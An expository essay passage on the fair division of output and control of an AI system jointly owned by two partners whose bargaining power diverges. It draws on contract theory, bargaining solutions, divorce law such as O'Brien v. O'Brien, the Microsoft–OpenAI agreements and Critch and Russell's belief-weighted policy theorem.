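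Suppose the shared AI could be run in three ways, giving A and B (50, 50), (70, 60) or (90, 55). Rawls would have them move from the equal split to (70, 60), because both gain, and stop there, because B would lose from a further move to (90, 55). Otsuka argues that this sequence is arbitrary. Both parties also gain if they go directly from (50, 50) to (90, 55), and A would then lose 20 units from a move to (70, 60). Since both unequal arrangements leave both parties better off than an equal split, mutual advantage over that split gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Otsuka defends the difference principle on other grounds, which depend on how particular people fare compared with how they could have fared. An arbitrator who removes threat advantage therefore knows where to start, but not how far to depart from equality when the total can grow.

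The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the argument is inconsistent because arbitrary advantages that could not justify inequality at the start seem to justify it later. Fisher and McClennen reply that it would be irrational to prefer equality when everyone could do better. This is a good reply when an equal split really would put the larger total out of reach, but a poor one when a party creates that difficulty itself. If A could get 55 alone and refuses to stay for less, B does better with 45 than with a breakdown, and should probably accept. But A could have stayed for 50, and the inequality helps B only because A has threatened to leave. Fisher and McClennen say that the bargaining they have in mind is not based on threat advantage, so their argument gives A no claim to the extra 5 units.

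A principal's say over the AI may call for stricter treatment than its share of the benefits. In the main version of Rawls's theory, people may not exchange certain basic liberties for economic gains, however large. If the AI's decisions bind people in B much as laws do, B's say resembles a political liberty, and A could not fairly obtain it by offering extra units, let alone by threatening to leave. The comparison is imperfect because B holds its votes as a state, and its citizens could lose influence over the AI while keeping all their liberties at home.

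### Mutual advantage without bargaining power

Many people share Rawls's intuition about threat advantage, but explaining it is harder. In house sales, wage talks and out-of-court settlements, each side's alternatives affect the terms, and most people accept this. Rawls also describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. If principles of justice are meant to benefit everyone, it seems they should take account of what each party could get without them. Someone who believes that justice benefits everyone and must ignore all differences in bargaining power has to explain how these claims are compatible.

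Rawls can remove the contradiction by measuring everyone's advantage from equality instead of from what they could get now. But then A has no self-interested reason to stay if it could do better alone.

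## The case for letting shares follow current power

Some philosophers try to derive justice from self-interest, a view that Brian Barry, who opposed it, called justice as mutual advantage. On this view, just terms leave every party better off than it would be without an agreement, so they bind a party only while it gains by keeping them. In *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, Cross (2001) reviews the debate over Barry's work and places the view in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, for whom the advantage might be no more than avoiding a violent death.

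On this view, A has a better argument for a larger share than its ability to leave. Cooperation now adds only 30 units a year, and an equal split of the 100 gives all 30 to B. A can justify asking for 65 by saying that this would give each partner half of the gain from cooperation, as the first agreement did.

The argument works only if all 50 of A's units should count. Supporters of mutual advantage disagree about whether they should, mainly because one party may have become strong by making the other weak.

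### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tries to show that moral rules are the rules that rational, self-interested people would agree to and keep. In many joint projects, each person does best by cheating while the others keep their word, but if everyone cheats, they all end up worse off. Gauthier proposes that people become disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, because people who can trust one another can cooperate.

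Gauthier's parties bargain without a veil of ignorance, so they know exactly how strong they are. Each first claims the most it could get without driving the other away. They then measure each party's concession as a fraction of what it could have gained over its fallback, and choose the deal that makes the largest fraction as small as possible. Gauthier calls this principle minimax relative concession. If the fallbacks are 50 and 20, A claims 80 and B claims 50, which together exceed the 100 available by 30. Each gives up 15, half of its possible gain, so A gets 65 and B gets 35.

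According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier stopped treating morality as a bargaining problem in 2013. His new principle selects the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain from cooperation is as large as possible. A would still get 65, because gains are again measured from what each party would have without the benefits of cooperation.

The starting point for bargaining is the part of the theory that could change A's share. Gauthier argues that it must not include gains that one party made by worsening another's situation. This condition, called the proviso, comes from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people who take something from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

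Suppose A persuaded a chip supplier to break its contracts with B and sell to A instead. B can no longer build as good a system of its own, so its fallback drops from 20 to 15. The extra chips account for 5 of the 30 units that A has added to its fallback. Suppose also that if the talks failed, A could buy up B's remaining supplies, which would leave A worse off by 2 units a year and B by another 10.

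Gauthier compares the proviso with two other starting points. The economist John Harsanyi started from the threat point, where each party does whatever most improves its bargaining position, even at some cost to itself. The economist James Buchanan started from what would happen if the parties simply didn't cooperate. Under the standard formula, the three starting points give different shares:

| Starting point | Fallbacks (A, B) | A's share | B's share |
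|---|---|---|---|
| A carries out its threat. | (48, 5) | 71.5 | 28.5 |
| The parties don't cooperate. | (50, 15) | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| The proviso removes the harm to B and A's gain from it. | (45, 20) | 62.5 | 37.5 |

A gets 5 fewer units under the proviso than in the unfiltered result. Half of that reduction comes from restoring B's fallback to 20, and the other half from removing the 5 units that A gained. If the arbitrator made only the second correction, A would still benefit from having weakened B.

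A keeps the rest of its advantage, because its effort, gamble, well-suited industries and unrelated growth did not make B worse off. A still gets 12.5 units more than it would under an equal split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a problem for the theory, since unequal talents could bring domination back even if the proviso removed every trace of past domination.

It is also unclear why a self-interested A should accept the proviso. If it is a moral rule that the parties must respect before they bargain, then not all morality comes from the agreement, contrary to the theory. Gauthier replies that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology. In the example, A's extra 5 units last only until B finds another supplier, and B will then want new terms.

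This reply is only partly convincing. If A could keep B short of chips for decades, self-interest would lead B to accept 32.5 units rather than be left with 15. The better reason to give B 37.5 units is the moral one that A should not have interfered with B's contracts.

### Comparing with a world that never existed

To apply the proviso, an arbitrator has to know what B would have had if A hadn't harmed it. The example sets this at 20. In practice, the supplier might have been about to cut its output anyway. In that case, B's fallback without A's interference might have been 17.5, and A's share would be 63.75 instead of 62.5.

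The usual test of whether one party has worsened another's situation is harder to apply, because it depends on what the second party could have expected if the first had not been there. Without A, perhaps nobody would have built the AI and B would have only 12 units. B's current 15 would then be an improvement, the proviso would remove nothing, and A would get 67.5. But B might instead have found a better partner and built up a fallback of 30. If the arbitrator restored that 30 and removed A's 5-unit gain, A would get 57.5. A's share therefore differs by 10 units a year depending on which alternative the arbitrator assumes, and nobody can observe either one.

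Courts estimate what would have happened without a particular wrong whenever they award damages. An arbitrator could similarly ask what B would have had if A had left the supplier alone and everything else had stayed the same. This narrower question can be answered, but it requires a list of acts that count as wrongs. If A had waited for B's contracts to expire and then outbid B, B would have lost the same chips, but many people would call that fair competition.

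### Buchanan on rights and renegotiation

Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) uses no proviso because it addresses a different question, that of why people comply with rules they never agreed to. According to its chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, people compare their position with what they could expect if everyone renegotiated the rules today, which Buchanan calls their renegotiation expectations. The further existing rights are from those expectations, the fewer people comply voluntarily and the more the community must spend on enforcement.

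His example also has two parties called A and B, renamed First and Second here. In anarchy, First would have 10 units and Second would have 2, after subtracting what each uses on fighting and defense. They agree to disarm, which gives each of them 5 more, so First has 15 and Second has 7. Years later, First comes to believe that they would do equally well in anarchy, with 6 each. The agreed division now looks fragile, because Second would lose much less by breaking it. First may therefore accept 13 and 9 to make its position more secure.

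First gives up only part of what a new bargain might take away. If the two started again from 6 each and split the gains equally, both would have 11. The move to 13 and 9 goes only halfway there, so rights can apparently last if they are close enough to what renegotiation would bring. In the AI partnership, B is in First's position because it now receives more than its strength would win. A proportional concession would raise A's share from 50 to 57.5, halfway to 65. Buchanan offers 13 and 9 only as an illustration, so 57.5 isn't a prediction, but the example suggests that B could secure the agreement without giving A a share that fully matches its strength.

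Buchanan also expects that people's willingness to concede will depend on the kind of wealth they have. Property that its owner couldn't defend without the rules is more vulnerable than a person's own skills, so people who own a lot of it have more reason to support a rearrangement. B's half of the AI is vulnerable in this way if A could take it over or disable it. A's trained workforce would probably keep much of its value after a break-up.

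In large communities, the danger is that the government may become reluctant to defend rights that no longer match people's real strength, especially if it is democratic. For shared AIs, this argument is stronger when the principals are states than when they are companies. States have no enforcer above them, so A's compliance matters from the start, whereas a judge will normally enforce a valid contract between companies even if one has become much stronger since signing it.

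None of this gives A a right to more. Buchanan insists that any change must start from existing rights and win everyone's agreement. If A imposed a new division while the old terms were in force, it would break the contract, even if the new division was closer to what renegotiation would produce. Buchanan deliberately leaves justice out of the argument, and remarks that people who give up some wealth in the name of justice may be protecting the rest. If B's ministers said fairness required giving A 57.5 units, he would suspect that they had calculated what they might lose by refusing.

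### Binmore on how fairness adjusts

The economist Ken Binmore goes further and uses power to explain fairness itself. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he argues that ideas of fairness evolved to help people choose among the many ways to cooperate. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* breaks his theory into three claims. Social conventions last when nobody gains by abandoning them alone. The efficient ones among these tend to spread, partly because groups compete. People then use fairness to choose one of the many that remain.

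The first claim rests on the folk theorem, a result in game theory. If people are patient, expect to keep dealing with each other and can see what the others do, they can sustain any outcome that gives each person at least what that person could secure alone. They need no outside enforcer, because each knows that the others will punish cheating. If A and B are dividing 100, and A can secure 50 alone and B can secure 20, any division that gives A between 50 and 80 could last. Power sets the limits of this range, and people use fairness to choose a point within it, which is why Binmore describes fairness as a way of balancing power and not a substitute for it.

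In Binmore's theory, people consider a division fair when each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to a number he calls a social index. Suppose the status quo is what A and B would have without a deal, so they have 30 units of gains to divide. If their indices are equal, A gets 15 of those units, for a total of 65. A's total is 70 if A's index is twice B's, and 60 if it is half of B's. People learn these indices by imitating others, without much conscious thought, and Binmore expects the indices to reflect the power structure of the society where people learned them.

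A stronger party won't necessarily get a larger fraction of the gains. Binmore's theory implies that people will think it fair for someone of high status to receive a smaller share than someone of lower status. If A's growth raised both its fallback and its status, the better fallback would increase what A receives and the higher status would reduce it. A could end up with 60, more than the old 50 but less than the standard formula gives.

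The economist Robert Sugden, whose comments appear alongside Binmore's lecture, doubts that people make such calculations. He gives the example of a busy crossroads where the driver who arrives first goes first. He says drivers follow this convention because others do, and that it probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many places. On this account, an equal split between A and B could outlast the balance of power that produced it because it is familiar and easy to check. Equal splits were similarly common in Anbarci and Feltovich's bargaining experiments until one person's fallback exceeded half of the total. In reply, Binmore agreed that conventions usually evolve gradually, but still thought that people judge fairness by imagining themselves in one another's places.

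The theory supports A less than it first seems to. Binmore uses it to explain how people settle everyday problems, such as who washes the dishes, and says that our sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a nation. He also presents the theory as a description of how fairness works. He argues that reformers waste their effort when society isn't ready, and asks what anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times. Perhaps urging it would have achieved little, but slavery was still unjust, although it fitted the balance of power and Aristotle defended it. A norm that has adjusted to A's strength might therefore be stable and widely accepted but still be unjust to B.

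### Whether leaving is a reason of justice

When A says it could leave, it gives B a reason to offer more. If A were bluffing, and convinced B that it could get 50 alone when it could get only 30, B would have just as strong a reason to concede, but A would plainly have no just claim to the extra units. So a reason to concede isn't enough to show that the other side deserves, or is owed, the concession.

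Supporters of mutual advantage can reply that they exclude fraud as well as force, so the terms must reflect what A could really get. A's best argument is then, again, that cooperation adds only 30 units and both should gain equally from it. This argument appeals to fairness rather than to A's power to leave, and B can dispute it by asking why gains should be measured from A's present fallback instead of from an equal division.

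Barry thought that a theory of justice should say which rules are just, why people would follow them, and how the two answers fit together. He thought mutual advantage fails because people agree to its rules out of self-interest, but then have the same reason to break them whenever they can get away with it. Rawls had a similar worry about a modus vivendi. Cross reports Gauthier's reply that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy, so people who look after their long-term interests will mostly keep their word. Jonathan Wolff thinks the outcome depends on how common cheating is and how quickly it spreads.

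Gauthier's reply works better against cheating than against renegotiation. Concern for its reputation may stop A from secretly taking more than its share, but A doesn't break its word if it waits for the agreement to expire and then asks for 65. Future partners might even prefer an ally whose demands follow a known formula.

Cross thinks stability is the wrong test because the work of justice is to overcome self-interest. Organizing self-interest more efficiently may be useful, but Cross wouldn't call it justice. Barry was willing to call mutual advantage a kind of justice because it does constrain people, and Cross compares this to calling a child's plastic hammer a hammer. That seems too dismissive of Gauthier's version, because its proviso places a real constraint on self-interest. It stops A from profiting from B's broken contracts even if A could get away with it. But this constraint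 is much weaker than Barry wanted, because he required that inequalities be justifiable to the people who get the least.

### Partners with little to offer

If shares depend on what each party adds, a party that adds nothing has no claim on the gains. If A's fallback reached 80, the standard formula would give B only its own 20, because A would no longer gain anything by cooperating. B would still own half of the AI, but the formula does not take ownership into account.

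Critics usually raise this objection on behalf of people with severe disabilities, and defenders have tried several replies. *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) argues that the objection assumes only contributors can benefit in a society based on mutual advantage. Peter Vanderschraaf's book *Strategic Justice* models a society in which helping vulnerable people becomes a stable convention.

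*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes two of the charges critics make against the theory. The first is that it can't protect vulnerable people at all. Vanderschraaf's model rebuts this by showing one case where it does. The second is that the protection depends on circumstances and isn't guaranteed. This is the charge that should worry B, and a single example can't rebut it. A might help a weakened B for years because it wanted a stable neighbor, and then stop when it no longer needed one.

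According to *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, a convention of helping people who can't contribute creates duties of humanity rather than justice under David Hume's theory. If that is right, B's citizens could ask A for help in an emergency, but they couldn't claim a share of the AI's output as their due. This is hard to accept when B paid for half of the system, since a shareholder doesn't lose her dividends because the company could now manage without her money.

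### What Nozick's view would let A keep

Another argument for A is based on ownership and comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. His entitlement theory judges a distribution by how it came about, not by whether it matches a pattern such as equality or merit. Under it, people are entitled to what they justly acquired from nature or received through a just transfer, such as a gift or a voluntary exchange. A third principle, rectification, deals with holdings that began with an injustice.

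Nozick's best-known example starts with any distribution the reader thinks is just. A million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents extra to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way.

A can compare its growth to Chamberlain's. If the first agreement let each partner use the AI for its own purposes, A took only permitted steps, so whatever it made belongs to it. This argument covers the 6 units from well-suited industries as well as the 12 from effort, because Nozick doesn't require people to deserve their advantages. It doesn't cover the 5 units from the chip supplier's broken contracts, for which A would owe B compensation. But if A had simply outbid B for the chips after those contracts expired, Nozick would probably let it keep the gain.

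The argument supports A's claim to what it already has, but it doesn't settle how the partners should divide next year's 100 units. For Nozick, a new agreement is a voluntary exchange, and any terms both sides freely accept are just. A may ask for 80 units, and B may refuse to give it more than 50. If they agreed on 65 for A and 35 for B, that split would be just, but so would an equal split if they agreed on that instead.

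Suppose two fishermen own a boat equally and use it on alternate days. One becomes rich because he works harder and knows where the fish are. The money is his, but he doesn't come to own more of the boat, and his partner still has an equal say in where they keep it and whether to sell it. He can offer to buy some of his partner's half, and his partner can decline. By the same reasoning, A's success with the AI doesn't give A a larger say over the AI's aims, because B's votes are part of what B owns.

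Joint ownership can also weaken A's threat to leave. If B owns half of the system, A may need B's consent to take a working copy, and if neither side keeps a copy, A's share under the standard formula is only 53.

This makes Nozick's theory a good defense of B's say, as long as B wants to keep it. Under Gauthier's approach, votes are one more thing to bargain over, and a stronger A can expect to win some of them, whereas under Nozick's, A has to buy them from B, who is free to refuse. But if B sold its veto over the AI's aims for 10 extra units a year, the sale would be just, and later regret would give B no claim to have the veto back.

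## Partners who grow stronger through the partnership

Gauthier would take away what A gained by harming B, and Nozick would let A keep whatever it made by permitted steps. Neither gives B much of a claim if A grew strong with B's help. Yet 24 of A's 30 new units came through an AI that B half owns, and B's engineers may have kept the system running while A's people learned to use it. Married couples face the same problem. One spouse pays the bills or raises the children while the other trains for a career, and the career then strengthens that spouse's position at home.

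### How winning one round helps in the next

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987 working paper, published as a book chapter in 1990) describes the household as a mix of cooperation and conflict. Everyone gains from cooperating, since one person's paid work usually depends on someone else's cooking and child care, but their interests conflict over how to divide the benefits. Sen accepts that a worse fallback tends to bring worse terms. He adds that people also get a worse deal if they attach little value to their own well-being or if their family thinks they contribute little, two influences that Nash left out.

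The family can misjudge who contributes. Sen observes that it tends to credit people for the money they bring in, not the time and effort they spend, so it overlooks the unpaid work that makes the earning possible. As evidence that outside earning matters, he compares regions of India. Haryana and Punjab, where women earned little outside the home, had only 87 or 88 women for every 100 men. Four southern states, where women earned more, had between 96 and 103. These regions differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

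Sen calls the link between one round of bargaining and the next "feedback transmission". The winner often gets education, training or a better job, which is pleasant now and improves the winner's fallback later, even if nobody planned it. The pattern can pass from one generation to the next, as people come to expect different work from men and women. The earlier calculation, in which A's share rises toward 80, is a simple case of this feedback, but it includes only the fallbacks, whereas in Sen's account the winner also comes to look like the bigger contributor.

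Suppose B's engineers spend the five years maintaining the AI while A's engineers retrain A's industries. The maintenance keeps the joint total at 100, but B's engineers learn skills that are worth little without the system. By the fifth year, A has a fallback of 50 and B has one of 20. A's success is also visible to everyone, while B's is harder to see because it consists of keeping the AI from breaking down. On Sen's account, both differences would hurt B in the new talks. Like Rawls, Sen finds it odd to call such a result just.

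The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the injustice her main subject in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). She argued that many women expect to do most of the child care and so prepare less for a career. After they marry, the couple gives priority to the husband's job because it already pays more. Each decision may be sensible at the time, but after ten years he would lose much less by leaving than she would, and she has less influence at home because both of them know it. Okin wanted the law to give both spouses an equal right to the household's earnings and the same standard of living after a divorce. The second proposal resembles the rule that A would pay B 15 units a year if they broke up, which brought their shares back to 50 each.

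### When say depends on earlier choices

Economists once modeled a household as if it had a single set of preferences, but they began to doubt this when they found that the same income leads to different decisions depending on who earns it. Newer "collective" models weight each spouse's preferences according to that spouse's power. Basu (2006), in *Gender and Say*, adds that these weights can depend on the household's decisions. In his model, a household is in equilibrium when its decisions fit the balance of power they create.

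The same couple could therefore settle into more than one arrangement. Suppose a wife wants a job and her husband prefers that she stay at home. If she has little say, she stays at home, earns nothing and still has little say. If she already has a job, her wages give her enough say to keep it. The spouses' tastes and the wages on offer are the same in both cases, so what the couple wanted at the start cannot explain either arrangement.

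The shared AI could produce a similar result. Suppose it has spare capacity, and A, who has the better fallback, decides how to use it. A can have the AI build tools for A's own industries, which adds 6 units to A's fallback, or take on a project that adds 4 units to the joint total. Under the standard formula, the tools would move 3 units from B's share to A's, while the joint project would give each partner 2 more. A chooses the tools, stays ahead and makes the same choice next time. If B had started slightly ahead, B would be taking units from A in the same way.

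The choice also wastes 4 units a year that the partnership could have had. Basu's model likewise allows inefficient equilibria. B could offer A 3 of the 4 units to choose the joint project, which would seem to leave both at least as well off as before, but A would also give up a stronger position in later rounds, and B can't easily make a binding promise to compensate A for that. The partners therefore have a reason to settle who controls spare capacity while they are still equally strong.

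### The medical license in *O'Brien v. O'Brien*

Michael and Loretta O'Brien were teachers at the same private school when they married in 1971. He had not finished college. She had a degree and a temporary teaching certificate, and needed 18 more months of classes to make it permanent. She gave up the chance to take them and worked while he finished college and studied medicine, first in Mexico and then in New York. Apart from a student loan, she provided 76% of the couple's income. He received his medical license in October 1980 and filed for divorce two months later. Apart from the license, the couple owned almost nothing of value.

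Her expert valued the license by comparing the average earnings of a general surgeon with those of a college graduate from 1985, when Michael would finish his training, to 2012, when he would turn 65. After allowing for taxes, inflation and interest, the expert put the present value of the difference at $472,000. He valued her contribution to Michael's medical education at $103,390. The trial court awarded her 40% of the license's value, or $188,800, in 11 annual payments.

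In *O'Brien v O'Brien* (1985), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, disagreed with an intermediate court and held that the medical license was marital property. State law defined marital property as all property either spouse acquired during the marriage, and it told judges to consider what each had contributed to the other's career, so it didn't matter that nobody could sell the license. The court also reasoned that the law treated marriage as an economic partnership. It thought few joint efforts fit that description better than the O'Briens' work to obtain the license, which had taken nearly all of their nine years together.

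The court also decided that Loretta should get more than her money back. It reasoned that a spouse who helps with the down payment on a house shares in any rise in its price, and it saw no reason to treat a license differently. Nor did it consider maintenance (regular payments to a former spouse) an adequate substitute, because the payments would stop if she remarried. The court reinstated the trial judgment, but the $188,800 was not yet final because it sent the case back for a review of the facts, which the trial judge had not explained how he weighed.

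Judge Meyer agreed with the result but worried about the forecast behind it. The expert had assumed Michael would become a surgeon, although Michael had testified that he wanted to return to internal medicine. A fixed debt might force him to stay in surgery. Meyer suggested that the legislature let courts revise such awards when the assumptions proved false. A and B could largely avoid this problem by basing each year's payment on what A actually earned that year.

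Later courts adjusted the percentage to how much a spouse had helped. In *Aguirre v. Sabbeth*, a wife received 30% of her husband's additional earning capacity as a veterinarian. She had not paid for his education directly, but she had supported his studies and worked full-time for most of that period. A husband who had contributed little to his wife's master's degree received 5%, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Husband Entitled to Only Five Percent of Wife's Enhanced Earning Capacity*.

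For A and B, the *O'Brien* rule would make A's AI-related growth partly B's if they separated. It would cover the 24 units that A gained through the AI. The other 6 resemble growth in property that a spouse owned before the marriage, which New York law leaves with its owner unless the other spouse helped to produce it. B's claim on the 24 units would improve its fallback and reduce A's by the same amount, so it would affect the terms even if the partners stayed together:

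| B's part of the 24 units | Fallbacks (A, B) | A's share of the 100 | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | (48.8, 21.2) | 63.8 | 36.2 |
| 30% | (42.8, 27.2) | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| 40% | (40.4, 29.6) | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| 50% | (38, 32) | 53 | 47 |

B paid for half of the AI and helped maintain it, so 5% seems too little. But A did the retraining and took the risk alone, so 50% seems too much. A figure near 30% or 40% would leave A with some reward for its growth, though much less than the 65 it would get if B had no claim.

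### The law that replaced the *O'Brien* rule

Many New York lawyers disliked the rule. *Law Revision Commission Report on Maintenance Awards* (2013), a post on a divorce lawyer's website, criticized the enormous sums couples usually had to spend on experts to value a degree or license. The state's Law Revision Commission had recommended abolishing the rule. In a comment on the later bill, the New York State Bar Association wrote that its family lawyers had long wanted the same change.

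The legislature made this change in 2015, for cases that began in 2016 or later. The sponsor's memo for *Senate Bill S5678* (New York State Senate, 2015) presents the bill as a compromise among lawyers' groups, mostly about formulas for maintenance. It mentions the end of the *O'Brien* rule in one line and gives no reason for ending it. The change is therefore weak evidence that legislators had rejected the idea of marriage as an economic partnership.

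Under current New York law, which the State Senate publishes as *Special controlling provisions*, a court may not divide the value of the extra earning capacity that a spouse gained from a license, degree or career. But when it divides the couple's other property, it must still consider what each spouse contributed to the other's earning capacity. A doctor now keeps the whole value of the license, but a spouse who supported the doctor's training may get more of the house and savings.

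If A and B followed this rule, A's fallback would stay at 50 and B's at 20. The arbitrator could still recognize B's help when dividing the 30 units that cooperation adds. Instead of 15 each, she might give B 20 and A 10, for totals of 60 for A and 40 for B. The statute contains no percentage, so another arbitrator could reasonably choose a different division.

This approach spares the arbitrator from valuing A's growth, but it works only if the partners have enough other property to divide. The O'Briens did not, so if they had divorced under the current law, Loretta would have had to rely mainly on maintenance. B could face the same difficulty, because the more its help strengthens A, the smaller the surplus becomes. If A's fallback reached 70, cooperation would add only 10 units, and B would have just 30 even if the arbitrator gave it all 10. The *O'Brien* rule avoids this problem because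 B's claim grows with A's gains.

Marriage law also deals with problems that A and B may not have. A judge dividing a couple's property must consider their age and health, whether a parent with custody needs the home, and whether either spouse was violent. Spouses may owe each other support, and few negotiate their careers through lawyers. A company does not grow old or raise children, and its shareholders can usually sell their shares. States are more like families than companies are, because their citizens have needs that a bad agreement could leave unmet, though one state does not normally owe another support.

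The central argument of *O'Brien* depends less on these differences. Quoting an earlier decision, the court said that a spouse has a right to part of the assets because the partnership produced them, not because the spouse needs them. On this view, desert rests on contribution. A struggled to make that case when its growth left the joint total at 100, but B can make it here because it did contribute to A's private gains. A can still reply that it has already compensated B for that help.

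### How Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms

Two companies with good lawyers can settle such questions for themselves, and Microsoft and OpenAI have done so several times. In 2019, OpenAI needed far more computing power than it could afford. OpenAI (2019) explained that selling a product was the obvious way to pay for it but would have changed the company's focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead. Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft (2019) announced that the companies would also build new supercomputing technology together on Azure, its cloud service.

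Microsoft's support then became central to OpenAI's growth. When the partnership was extended in 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it trained all of its models on systems the two companies had built together. Microsoft (2023) promised to spend more on those systems and to use OpenAI's models throughout its own products. By October 2025, Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

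The next table gives the main terms at four dates. The terms for the last two dates come from the companies' joint announcements, which OpenAI published in October 2025 and April 2026. The 2023 definition of AGI was confidential, but Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a press account of it that drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

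| Date | Microsoft's investment | Computing | Rights to OpenAI's models | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider. | Microsoft is the preferred partner for bringing the technology to market. | OpenAI plans to license only some "pre-AGI" technology. |
| January 2023 | Several billion dollars more | Azure remains exclusive for all of OpenAI's work. | Microsoft can use the models across its products. | AGI reportedly means systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. |
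| October 2025 | A stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion | OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft loses its right of first refusal. | Microsoft's rights are exclusive until AGI, and its access to models and products lasts through 2032. | Independent experts must confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. |
| April 2026 | Microsoft remains a major shareholder. | Azure is the primary cloud, but OpenAI can sell on any other. | Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technological progress. |

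Microsoft's exclusivity ended in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have only a right of first refusal over new computing capacity, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the work before going elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. It gave up the right of first refusal that October. When OpenAI announced new partners, including Amazon, in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's exclusive license and the revenue sharing were unchanged, but the companies changed both two months later.

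These concessions are the clearest sign of OpenAI's new bargaining power. In 2019 it needed one large backer, but by April 2026 it had agreements with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Each relaxation of exclusivity also made it easier for OpenAI to work with other companies, which would have strengthened its position in the next negotiation, much like Sen's feedback. But the announcements don't show who asked for what, and Microsoft may have been glad to let others finance some of the computing OpenAI wanted.

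The October 2025 agreement is harder to explain by OpenAI's strength alone, because Microsoft also gained much from it. OpenAI could previously decide by itself that it had reached AGI, which could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Fortune describes this power as possible leverage and reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would use it too early. Under the new terms, experts would check any such claim, and Microsoft would keep access to the models even after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI independently, which The Decoder reports it had been barred from doing until 2030. In return, Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and gave up some control over OpenAI's computing and products.

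Both companies therefore improved their fallbacks. OpenAI could turn to other cloud providers, while Microsoft could use OpenAI's models for several more years and build its own. This resembles the break-up rule under which A and B both keep a copy of the AI, except that Microsoft's license has an end date. It also shares that rule's drawback, which is that each partner has less reason to stay.

Microsoft solved part of the *O'Brien* problem by contracting for shares in OpenAI. In October 2025 its stake was worth about ten times the $13 billion it had put in, so its return grew with OpenAI's success and far exceeded reimbursement. The stake would have been 32.5% if new investors had not diluted it, so the reduction does not show that Microsoft made a concession to a stronger OpenAI. B could likewise have asked at the start for a percentage of A's private gains from the AI. Unlike Microsoft's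 shares, that percentage would give B no claim on what A did without the AI.

Neither company publicly defended the changes as fair to the other. Microsoft came closest in January 2025, when it wrote that revenue sharing in both directions ensured "that both companies benefit" from greater use of the models. The April 2026 announcement cited flexibility and certainty. When the companies mentioned sharing the benefits widely, they meant with the public. They didn't argue that Microsoft's early support had earned it particular terms, or that OpenAI's achievements entitled it to better ones. But companies write such announcements for customers and investors, and their negotiators may have discussed fairness in private.

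A could cite these negotiations to show that successful partners often ask for new terms and get them. But a signed contract shows what each side was willing to accept, and Luban's example of Rich and Poor shows why acceptance isn't enough to make terms just. Microsoft was also much better placed than B to make concessions. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of its total, in the quarter that ended in September 2026. Microsoft could accept a smaller part of a fast-growing business and still earn more than before, whereas B has no such growth to make up for what it concedes.

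## Shares that move by rules agreed in advance

Microsoft and OpenAI had to renegotiate each time one of them wanted different terms. Partners can avoid some of this by agreeing at the start how their shares will change later. If A and B had signed such a rule while both had fallbacks of 20, A could justify its larger share in the fifth year by citing the rule instead of its bargaining strength, and B would find it harder to call that share a windfall. How much harder depends on what the rule measures and how strong each side's bargaining position was when they signed it.

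### Weights that follow predictions

For AI, the idea goes back to a theorem that Critch and Russell proved in 2017. It concerns Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be improved for one principal without making things worse for another. John Harsanyi had shown that when principals have the same beliefs, an AI with such a policy acts as if it gave each one's interests a fixed weight and maximized the total. Critch and Russell show that when beliefs differ, the weights must change as the AI makes observations. The AI must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal's beliefs gave to what it has since observed. It must also use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal.

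In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 units, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20 units. If they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units.

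The changing weights produce this result. Alice and Bob start at 50/50. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the weights become 90/10. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20, so she gets it all. At 50/50, giving her the whole cake would score only 15. Alice needs a weight above two thirds to be sure of the whole cake. If the robot gave her such a weight permanently, she would also get the green cakes.

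The weights shift toward the partner who gave the higher probability to what the AI then observes. Suppose they start at 50/50 and the shared AI observes A outgrowing B. If both partners had given this an even chance, the weights stay at 50/50, however strong A has become. If A had given it an 80% chance and B 40%, they move to about 67/33 in A's favor. Had the forecasts been reversed, B's weight would rise to about 67 just as A became the stronger partner. So A can't cite the theorem to argue that its growth should earn it more say.

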